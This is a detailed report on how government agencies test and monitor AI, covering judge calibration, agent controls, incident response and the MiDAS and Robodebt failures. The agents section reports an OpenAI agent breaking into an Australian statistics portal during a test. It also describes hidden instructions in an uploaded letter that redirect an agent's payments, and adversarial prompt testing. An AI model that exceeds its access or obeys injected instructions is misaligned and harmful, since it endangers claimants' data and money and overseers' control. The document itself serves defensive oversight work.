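The calibration figures come from a sample too, and their uncertainty can swamp everything else. Suppose the judge grades *n* answers and flags a share *p*, and the experts' calibration set contains *g* acceptable answers and *w* wrong ones. Writing *S* for sensitivity and *C* for specificity, Lee and colleagues' formula for the standard error is:

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² × *C*(1 − *C*)/*g* + *e*² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*w* ) / (*S* + *C* − 1)

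With 2,000 judged answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 percentage points, so the estimate of 4.6% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 11%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from measuring the judge's specificity, the share of acceptable answers it correctly leaves unflagged. Because almost all answers are acceptable, a small error in that share changes the estimate a lot.

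The agency would do better to skip the judge and have experts grade 200 random answers, which gives a margin of error of about 2.9 points. Calibrating the judge would require 100 wrong answers, and finding them at this error rate would mean reading about 2,200.

Lee and colleagues found that judges have the greatest statistical advantage when about half of the answers are wrong. In one test, about which of two chatbot replies people preferred, human grading alone was more precise than any of the seven judges. On an easier benchmark, even a fairly small model did better than human grading alone.

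The agency can also combine the two methods. It starts with the experts' error rate on a random sample and adjusts it if the judge's flags suggest that the sample was unusual:

estimate = experts' error rate + λ × (judge's flagged rate on all answers − its flagged rate on the experts' sample)

The weight λ depends on how good the judge is, and here it would be about 0.39. If the experts find errors in 5% of their sample, and the judge flags 10% of that sample but 8% of all answers, the estimate is 5% + 0.39 × (8% − 10%) = 4.2%. This reduces the margin of error by a modest amount, about an eighth. A useless judge would have a weight near zero, so it would barely change the estimate.

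A judge is more useful for finding errors than for counting them. About 40% of the answers it flags are wrong, compared with 4.6% of answers overall, so staff who read the flagged answers find almost nine times as many errors per answer as they would by reading answers at random. The selective labels problem applies here too, so staff still need to read some unflagged answers.

### How reliable the judges are

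Vendors often report how frequently their judge agrees with people, but this figure can make a judge look much better than it is. The judge above agrees with experts on 94% of answers, but a program that passed every answer would agree with them on more than 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two graders agree on a share *a* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

kappa = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

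A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The example judge would agree with experts on about 88% of answers by chance, so its kappa is (0.938 − 0.881)/(1 − 0.881), or 0.48. The program that passes everything scores zero.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 model judges and found the same gap between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance (kappa). On one widely used set of chatbot comparisons, 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The judges' rankings also depended heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on that set and twentieth on another with objectively correct answers. An agency therefore can't pick a judge from a general leaderboard and assume it will grade benefits advice well.

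A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Two judges in the study gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, yet clearly favoured answers based on whether they came first or second. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this bias. The older worry that judges prefer longer answers has mostly gone, as none of the 21 judges had more than a tiny preference for them.

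Different judges also disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time across repeated trials, but different judges agreed only 76% of the time. An agency that replaces its judge may therefore see the measured error rate jump even though the chatbot hasn't changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this as a measurement problem and recommends examining bias and shared errors as well as accuracy. Before switching, the agency can run the new judge on answers its experts have already graded.

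### Errors that the judge shares with the chatbot

If the chatbot and the judge both learned an outdated benefit rule during training, the judge may approve the answers that most need correcting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random.

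The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. As judges, models tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger ones, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as an error.

Using a judge from another company therefore helps, but less than one might hope. Using a different type of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built for such decisions, and the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was similar training, unwritten conventions in the grading or something else.

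The correction formula can account for shared errors if the agency measures sensitivity on real mistakes by its own chatbot. Testers often plant errors instead, for example by changing a deadline in a good answer. A judge might catch 90% of planted errors but only half of the real ones. If 8% of answers are flagged and specificity is the same, the formula gives an error rate of 3.5% with a sensitivity of 90%, and 6.7% with a sensitivity of 50%.

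### When the vendor updates the model

A chatbot's behaviour can change suddenly when a vendor replaces the model behind it. In *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says* (Bordoloi, 2026), Bill English, who is responsible for AI at the inspector general's office of the US General Services Administration (GSA), warns that annual reviews are insufficient for systems that can change significantly within weeks or months. The article quotes no test results. *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) reports that testers of a public chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport had to cope with platform upgrades during their pilot.

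Filters can change too. LionGuard 2 relies on an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers, and Tan and colleagues warn that they might have to retrain and retest the filter if that model is updated. Under the UK testers' framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, teams should retest after every change and keep version records, because otherwise they can't reproduce a fault.

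The cheapest test is a regression set, a fixed list of questions that the agency runs on every version to check whether anything has stopped working. Suppose the old version gets 450 of 500 questions right. The new one corrects 30 of the old mistakes but gets 18 questions wrong that the old one got right, for a total of 462. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92.4%, although if the two versions were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time. The 18 new failures deserve more attention than the overall score. If most of them concern carers, the update could harm carers even though the score rose.

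The set should include attempts to misuse the chatbot. GovTech tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic harmful or inappropriate prompts and 33,600 harder versions, 21 for each basic prompt. The prompts covered offensive content, specialised advice such as medical advice, and politics. The testers wanted the chatbots to refuse, and found that a model judge was the best way to detect refusals because they can take many forms. A search for "I cannot", for example, would miss "That's a question for your doctor". Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for developers to fix them before release, but they give no safety scores. They also point out that such a score doesn't measure usefulness, since a chatbot that refused every question would get full marks.

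GovTech has since built a testing platform, Litmus, which it says can run such checks automatically as part of each software release. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also publishes voluntary testing guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), based partly on a pilot with more than 30 companies.

In the United States, GSA tests models before federal employees can try them on its USAi platform. Officials told FedScoop that the agency checks models for safety problems such as hate speech, measures how well they answer questions, and has testers attack them. GSA's AI chief told FedScoop that the agency approves whole "model families" that pass and can take the results to a safety board. This saves each agency from repeating the general tests. But these tests provide little evidence about a particular benefits chatbot,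 whose errors may come from its search software or its instructions.

After the regression set, the agency does a side-by-side run. It sends copies of live questions to the new version, but users see only the old version's answers. This silent trial tests the update on questions that nobody thought to put in the regression set.

Reusing the judge's old calibration for the new version can reverse the result. If the judge flags 8% of the old version's answers and 6% of the new version's, the error rate under the old calibration appears to fall from 4.6% to 1.5%. But the new version might write more persuasively, so that the judge catches only 40% of its errors and passes 98% of its acceptable answers. Its true error rate would then be (0.06 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.98 − 1), or about 10.5%.

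Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting for a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two real models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. With one calibration for both models, the correction put Gemma about 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction formula divided by a number that didn't apply to Gemma. Combining human and judge grades separately for each model got the direction right but exaggerated the difference. It is safest to have experts grade a fresh sample from every major new version.

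The last step is a staged release. The agency might give the new version to 5% of users for a week, then to 25%, and then to everyone, while experts grade a random sample at each stage. This limits the damage from a fault that the earlier tests missed. It works only if the agency can go back to the old version, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the previous model available for a while.

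### Agents that take actions

An agent can change a record or send a payment before anyone checks its work, so oversight has to start with what the agent is able to do. In September 2026, the OECD working group on agents in government warned that the technology was developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026) summarises, in Korean, an OECD report from the same month. The OECD researchers interviewed 25 organisations, including companies and government bodies, and none had given its agents unrestricted autonomy. Organisations commonly limited the task and required human approval for irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting data. The interviewees lacked good tools for evaluating agents. The evidence is thin, since only 25 of the 74 organisations contacted agreed to take part, nine of those were Japanese,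 and nobody measured how well the controls worked.

Permission limits are the strongest of these controls if ordinary software enforces them outside the model. For example, an agent that handles changes of address needs permission to read one applicant's record and update the address, but not to change bank details. If an uploaded letter contains hidden instructions to redirect the applicant's payments, the agent may well follow them, but the payment system will reject the request. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to change bank details would be much weaker, because the hidden instructions might override it.

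Limits also have to cover sequences of actions. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that common filters check individual inputs and outputs, whereas safety methods from robotics can restrict a whole sequence of actions. For example, an agent that looks up 5,000 applicants in an hour may be leaking data, even though each lookup is routine and passes every filter. A cap on the number of records it can look up per hour would stop this.

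Approval steps cover actions that are sometimes right but too risky to leave to the agent. IMDA's framework for agents recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. An official who receives 400 requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs more than three hours, and will probably start approving them without reading. The agency could test this by adding 20 requests that should be refused, with safeguards so that none takes effect. If the official approves six of them, the approval step is missing roughly 30% of bad requests. Asking for approval only where it matters may make people more careful.

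The UK testers' framework adds that teams should test how an agent behaves during long periods without supervision, and whether it hands the case to a person when it reaches its limits. Teams can't learn either of these from a short demonstration with an engineer watching.

An action log records what the agent did, in what order, with whose permission and on whose approval. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, recommends giving each agent an identifier and making its log tamper-evident. One way is to store with each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if an old entry is changed, the code stored with the next one no longer matches. The agent should also lack permission to edit the log. Even a complete log may be hard to interpret, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models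 are becoming harder to monitor.

Someone also has to read the logs promptly. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending during an internal test broke into an Australian government statistics portal and gained enough access to write files to the server. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), the government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but OpenAI says it didn't discover the intrusion until 11 August, 54 days later. The agent belonged to OpenAI, so permission limits on the government's own agents wouldn't have helped. The portal's operators needed their own alerts for any unexpected access.

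## What happens after an alert

Agencies can lose time after an alert while staff work out whether the problem is real and who is allowed to switch the system off. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents, so for now an agency has to write much of its response plan itself. A sensible plan has eight steps.

| Step | What software can do alone | What needs an accountable official |
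|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alert | Repeat the check and look for missing or duplicated data | Have staff read a sample of the files |
| Grade its severity | Apply limits that the agency set in advance | Change the grade |
| Limit or stop the system | Stop flags from delaying payments | Switch the system off, or keep it on despite the alert |
| Move cases to a fallback | Send new cases there | Choose the fallback and find staff for it |
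| Find the cause | Compare inputs and versions before and after the change | Decide whether the explanation is convincing |
| Correct past decisions | List everyone affected and recalculate their cases | Cancel debts and approve compensation |
| Retest | Rerun old cases and score new ones silently | Decide whether the evidence is good enough |
| Restart | Increase the share of cases in stages | Approve the restart |

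An accountable official is a named person who has the authority to stop the system and must answer for the decision. Software can safely act alone when the action is easy to reverse and protects claimants, but it shouldn't restart itself after a serious fault.

Pausing a system can also do harm. If a benefits model stops and its flagged applications sit in a queue, the applicants go unpaid. A fail-safe, which puts a failing system into a less harmful state, therefore has to specify what happens to the waiting cases. A benefits office might pay on the normal timetable and check the flagged applications later, while an airport might send travellers from a broken face recognition gate to an officer.

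### When wrongful flags double for one group

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 benefit applications a month, 2,000 of them from self-employed people. Its model normally wrongly flags 190 of those 2,000, and each flag delays payment by about three weeks.

On 1 March the tax office starts sending self-employed people's earnings as one yearly total, and the agency's software divides the total by 12. A gardener who earned £12,000 between April and September now appears to have earned £1,000 in January, although she truthfully reported no earnings for that month. The model treats the mismatch as a likely error. Wrongful flags for self-employed applicants double to 380 a month.

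The alert comes four weeks later, once reviewers have finished the first week's cases. They found 95 wrongful flags among 500 self-employed applicants, compared with the usual 48 or so. The count would rarely differ from the usual figure by more than 13 by chance. To confirm the alert, a senior caseworker reads 30 of the files and checks that reviewers haven't changed how they record results.

Under the agency's plan, a doubling for any group is serious if flags delay payments. The software therefore starts paying self-employed applicants on time and queues their flags for later review. An official must then decide whether to keep this arrangement. About 100 of the 2,000 applications contain real errors, and the model would normally catch 80 of them. If each error costs £250 a month, the agency risks overpaying £20,000 a month to spare 380 people a wrongful delay. The official accepts that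 cost and leaves the model running for everyone else.

The log shows that the extra flags began on 1 March, when the earnings field changed but the model version stayed the same. Engineers rerun the March cases with the true monthly figures, and the extra flags disappear.

The agency then recalculates all 2,000 self-employed cases from March, whether or not anyone complained. It pays what it owes and removes any marks of suspicion the fault left on people's records. It also contacts applicants who withdrew during a review, because the log would otherwise show their cases as normal closures.

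The agency retests the repair by running the model for two weeks without letting its flags delay anyone, while reviewers check the flagged files. They should find about 95 wrongful flags among 1,000 self-employed applicants if the repair worked and about 190 if it didn't. The official approves the restart. The team also adds a nightly check for applicants whose earnings are identical every month, which would have revealed the fault on the first night.

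### Why stopping is hard

If the fault had affected everyone, staff might have had to screen all 20,000 applications by hand. At 15 minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 33 full-time employees. An agency that cut those jobs when it bought the model would no longer have those employees to do the screening.

It can't replace them quickly either. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that official training for staff who decide US unemployment claims typically takes six to eight weeks, and that many need far longer to feel competent. During those six to eight weeks, the agency in the example would receive another 28,000 to 37,000 applications. Hiring can also slow the work at first, because experienced staff have to train the newcomers. After California's unemployment agency hired more people early in the pandemic, some tasks took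 two to five times longer.

Payments also have deadlines. The US Department of Labor expects states to make 87% of first unemployment payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state. An official who stops a faulty model could miss that target within weeks, and the backlog would be obvious. The people the model wrongly flags are scattered and often don't complain, so leaving it on can look like the safer choice, even when the law requires the agency to stop using it.

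An agency can prepare by continuing to screen a random 5% of applications by hand. In the example, this takes 250 hours a month, less than two full-time jobs. It keeps a few people in practice and lets the agency compare their decisions with the model's.

### Choosing a fallback

The quickest fallback is usually an earlier version of the model, which the agency may be able to restore in minutes. This works if the new version caused the fault. In the example, it would have failed because the old model would have received the same averaged earnings. An old model may also apply last year's benefit rules.

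Simple rules are easier to explain and check. For instance, the agency could review only applications that lack proof of rent or identity. But rules miss unusual errors, and a bad rule causes the same mistake in every case it covers.

When nobody yet knows what went wrong, the best fallback is for caseworkers to handle cases manually, because they can call the people concerned and ask about their circumstances. This is also the slowest fallback, and caseworkers have biases of their own, as Amsterdam found when it tested its welfare staff.

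A mixture is often more practical. Ho and colleagues point out that some unemployment claims are straightforward, such as a layoff that the employer doesn't dispute. Simple rules could approve those, leaving staff more time for the difficult ones. The agency should practise switching to whichever fallback it chooses, because one that nobody has used for two years may not work.

### Does human review make a system safe?

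Many agencies respond to concerns about a model by promising that a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

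Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people are bad at overseeing models. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong advice, and when they override a model, they often make the result worse. Police in London judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

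Staff are also poorly matched to the task of spotting a model's mistakes, since agencies typically buy a model because it predicts better than their staff do.

The second flaw is that the promise of human review makes a bad system seem acceptable and shifts blame to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face recognition match, the police chief and the vendors, who had chosen to deploy the technology, blamed the investigators. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works, and to get public approval before using it. If a model needs frequent overrides, the agency should fix or drop it.

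Experiments on how officials follow algorithmic advice have had more mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt the prediction.

- In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.
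- The second, with 904 people, had the same result. But participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.
- The third tested 1,345 civil servants. They didn't favour the algorithm either, and the stereotype effect did not appear.

The third experiment took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade. The experiments compared the two kinds of advice with each other, so they do not show whether people trust both too much. The stereotype result matters for the example above because a reviewer who already suspects self-employed people of hiding income may accept exactly the flags that are wrong.

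The best reply to Green is that reviewers do better when they have training, time, independent information and real authority. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who saw some wrongly calculated risk scores, and Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the errors. The paper also cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance, while having to justify decisions reduces it.

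Recent trials support part of this reply. In the Swedish breast-screening trial that reported its final results in 2026, radiologists working with AI found more cancers while doing less reading. These specialists could examine the images themselves. But the trial measured the whole screening process, so it doesn't show how often they caught the software's mistakes.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI tool for drafting follow-up questions about unemployment claims. Eight staff at Colorado's unemployment agency wrote questions for real past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. All eight found it useful. But it saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had used AI saw no clear improvement.

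Reviewers also compared the trial staff's unaided questions with those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the trial staff's questions in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. The trial staff had no backlog to clear, which may explain the difference, but they may also have been more skilled or tried harder because researchers were watching. The trial supports giving staff more time, but it doesn't show that more time makes them good overseers, because it didn't test whether they catch wrong AI advice.

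Agencies often hope to save time with AI. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent criticises the state's AI tool for unemployment appeals, which cited incorrect statutes during testing. Officials say they have fixed this. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes per case, while a complex appeal might take a person three hours without the tool. Someone who spends 20 minutes reviewing such an appeal can check that a statute exists, but may not notice that the tool left out important testimony.

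Green's main conclusion holds up well. Human review can make a system safer, but an agency shouldn't count on it without measuring how many errors the reviewers catch under their normal workload.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in late 2013 to run its unemployment benefits and detect fraud. The state was under pressure to do so because it had cut $3 billion in spending after the recession, and its auditor had found that the Unemployment Insurance Agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

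The software used logic trees, a form of fixed rules, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* sets out how claimants who sued say it worked:

1. MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, including weeks in which the person had truthfully reported no income.
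2. If the result didn't match the claim, it sent an online questionnaire, sometimes to an account that the person no longer used.
3. If the person didn't reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, it recorded deliberate fraud.
4. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the decision too late.

The agency had plenty of warning. Metro Times reported a backlog of 23,000 appeals and nearly $57 million in penalties. Either figure should have prompted someone to check a sample of cases, although rising penalties can also look like success against fraud. According to the claimants, some appeal judges who raised concerns had their fraud cases taken away. The state auditor found that the agency left more than 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. A local television station, FOX 17 (2016), had reported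 on false accusations for about a year.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, about 22 months after they began. The state auditor's criticism came later. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that MiDAS had approved benefits, paid them and then reversed its approvals.

Of 22,427 automatic findings that officials later checked, more than 93% involved no fraud, according to the claimants' account of the auditor's figures. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff played some part. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 6,872 (47.5%) of the first 14,454.

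Staff involvement may have prevented some mistakes, or staff may have handled stronger cases. Either way, the agency reversed nearly half of the findings on review. Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals. The agency reversed those cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, so a reversal often meant that the evidence was too weak, without proving the person innocent.

In August 2017 the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports a final reversal rate of 85% of 62,784 cases. That rate is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, because the agency would have had to reverse almost every case still unreviewed in May.

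Refunds didn't make up for all the harm. Carr reports that people had lost homes and cars, gone bankrupt and failed credit checks years later. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million to settle a lawsuit that began in 2015. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the launch, and Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people had joined. According to the State of Michigan (2023), people did not qualify if the state had first collected money from them before 9 March 2015.

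In a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), two agency supervisors avoided liability. The appeals court explained that the four remaining claimants hadn't shown that the procedures in their cases broke any clearly established law.

Michigan now bans fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer. Green's objection applies to this ban too. The claimants alleged that when staff began checking MiDAS's findings after August 2015, their review involved no more discretion than the automated process.

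### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government used Robodebt, a rule-based calculation with no machine learning, to find people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove it wrong or repay the amount they had supposedly been overpaid.

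Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then correctly reported no income during six months on benefits. Robodebt would average those earnings over the whole year and count A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. The software worked as designed, so it would have passed verification. A drift monitor would have missed the error too, because the calculation was wrong from the first day.

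The main warnings came from people, and the first came before launch. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out most of this timeline:

| Date | What happened | Who knew or acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with social security law | Department of Social Services |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approved the scheme from a proposal that didn't mention averaging or the legal problem | Ministers |
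| Late 2016 | Critics said publicly that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful | Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme |
| January 2017 | The department paused the scheme to make improvements | Department of Human Services |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found the scheme lawful, and it resumed | Ombudsman |
| September 2019 | The government's senior legal adviser said that parts of the averaging process were unlawful | Federal government |

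A former director at the Department of Social Services called the 2014 advice "black and white", according to SBS. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an official in the other department objected that year because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A colleague agreed but felt time pressure to continue.

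The 2017 pause was the department's best chance to limit the damage, but it worked on problems with how the scheme was running and kept the unlawful calculation. Most of the people affected were reviewed after that, with 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards, according to the Australian Government's response to the later public inquiry.

The Ombudsman might have stopped Robodebt, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. An outside check works only if the investigator can get the original documents, including, in this case, the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice. The public inquiry found that officials had deliberately withheld those instructions.

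Shortly after the 2019 advice, and about five years after the first legal warning, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money it had collected, which SBS puts at more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people. The University of Sydney (2023) counts 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. It puts the cost to public revenue at A$1.751 billion, whereas officials had expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion.

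The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined why lawyers, a tribunal, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator had failed to stop the scheme. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the key admissions couldn't serve as evidence in a criminal trial.

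## Legal duties to test and monitor, and how far they are met

MiDAS and Robodebt applied rules written by people, so the main US and EU rules on government AI would not cover similar systems. The US rules exclude software whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules", and the preamble to the EU AI Act has a similar exclusion. For systems that learn from data, both sets of rules require tests before launch and monitoring afterwards, but agencies and vendors mostly judge their own compliance.

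### Seven minimum practices in the United States

The US rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that is usually cited by its number, M-25-21. It covers federal agencies' use of AI, except in national security systems. It doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and do most of the day-to-day work of food assistance.

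Agencies must apply seven practices to high-impact AI. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions in certain fields, including benefits, fraud detection, hiring and medical diagnosis.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the system and plan how to reduce its risks | No pass mark or minimum number of cases |
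| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, and have an official sign to accept the risk | The "independent" reviewer can work for the agency |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its use | "Where feasible" |
| Staff training | Train and assess the people who act on the output | The agency sets the schedule |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and a fail-safe | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" |
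| Appeals | Offer a timely human review | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they report | "Where appropriate" |

The 2025 memo calls for testing that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and mentions tests in real-world conditions only in its advice on buying AI. An agency could test a benefits model on 50 old applications and record the first practice as complete. The 2024 guidance was stricter about testing. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, it made real-world testing and independent evaluation preconditions for launch.

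Agencies often can't inspect a vendor's model, but the memo still requires them to test it. They can send cases to the service and record the outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. Sending cases is usually safer because the agency sees every output. If the vendor runs the test, the agency should withhold the correct answers and calculate the error rates from the raw outputs, since a vendor that knows the answers can tune its model to them.

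Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all seven practices. They then had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact system that didn't comply. The memo includes no penalty for an agency that keeps such a system running.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary.

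### The exemption for pilots

A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it meets four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency keeps a central record.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the seven practices anyway "where practicable".

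There is a reasonable case for some exemption. An agency can't fully assess a system's effects before anyone has used it. In a small test, such as 200 volunteers trying a chatbot that explains passport forms, the paperwork could cost more than the test itself. In a silent trial, most of the missing safeguards would make little difference.

The exemption is much harder to defend when a pilot affects people's payments. Someone whose rent money arrives three weeks late suffers as much, and needs an appeal as badly, in a pilot as after a full launch. Amsterdam's pilot screened nearly 1,600 welfare applications, and a similar American pilot could qualify for the exemption because the memo doesn't define "limited".

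The opt-out may not help these applicants either, because it covers people who "interact with the AI", and an applicant whose file a model scores in the background arguably doesn't interact with it. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, but the memo has no such rule for pilot certificates. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does require agencies to list pilots in their inventories, though.

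A better exemption would limit a pilot to the number of cases needed to answer its research question. The earlier comparison of false positive rates needed about 5,400 applications, so an agency making that comparison could publish the calculation and end the pilot at that number. It could postpone the full impact assessment until it had the results, but it would still need an appeal route, a fail-safe and monitoring from the first day.

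### What agencies can get from vendors

A US agency gets a vendor's test results and logs only if the contract provides for them. M-25-21 encourages agencies to document a product's limits and the origin of its training data, to keep testing the product after purchase, and to check that the vendor hasn't trained the model on the test data. It also recommends contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. None of these recommendations mentions logs of individual decisions.

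Contract terms are especially important for monitoring. If the vendor of a benefits model supplies only a monthly accuracy figure, the agency can't work out which applicants a fault affected. The contract needs to require the vendor to provide the inputs, score, model version and threshold for every case. An agency that doesn't ask for these records before signing may be unable to get them later, just as emergency managers at FEMA couldn't require tests once they had signed.

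The EU rules are firmer, although they don't apply yet. A vendor will have to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and explain how to collect its logs. If an agency builds its own high-risk system on a company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the agency needs to comply. A 2026 amendment made breaches of that duty punishable by fines.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

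For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, which removes personal details from documents |
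| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use didn't meet all the requirements |
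| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

The VA's 90 entries are the most substantial evidence of compliance, and they include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. But a completed field shows only that the agency reported doing a test, not how many cases the test covered or whether the tool did well.

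FedScoop found that very few agencies were using waivers. It described one, in which the Energy Department waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory even though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because they need renewing every year, whereas an agency can remove most of the duties in one step by reclassifying a system or calling it a pilot.

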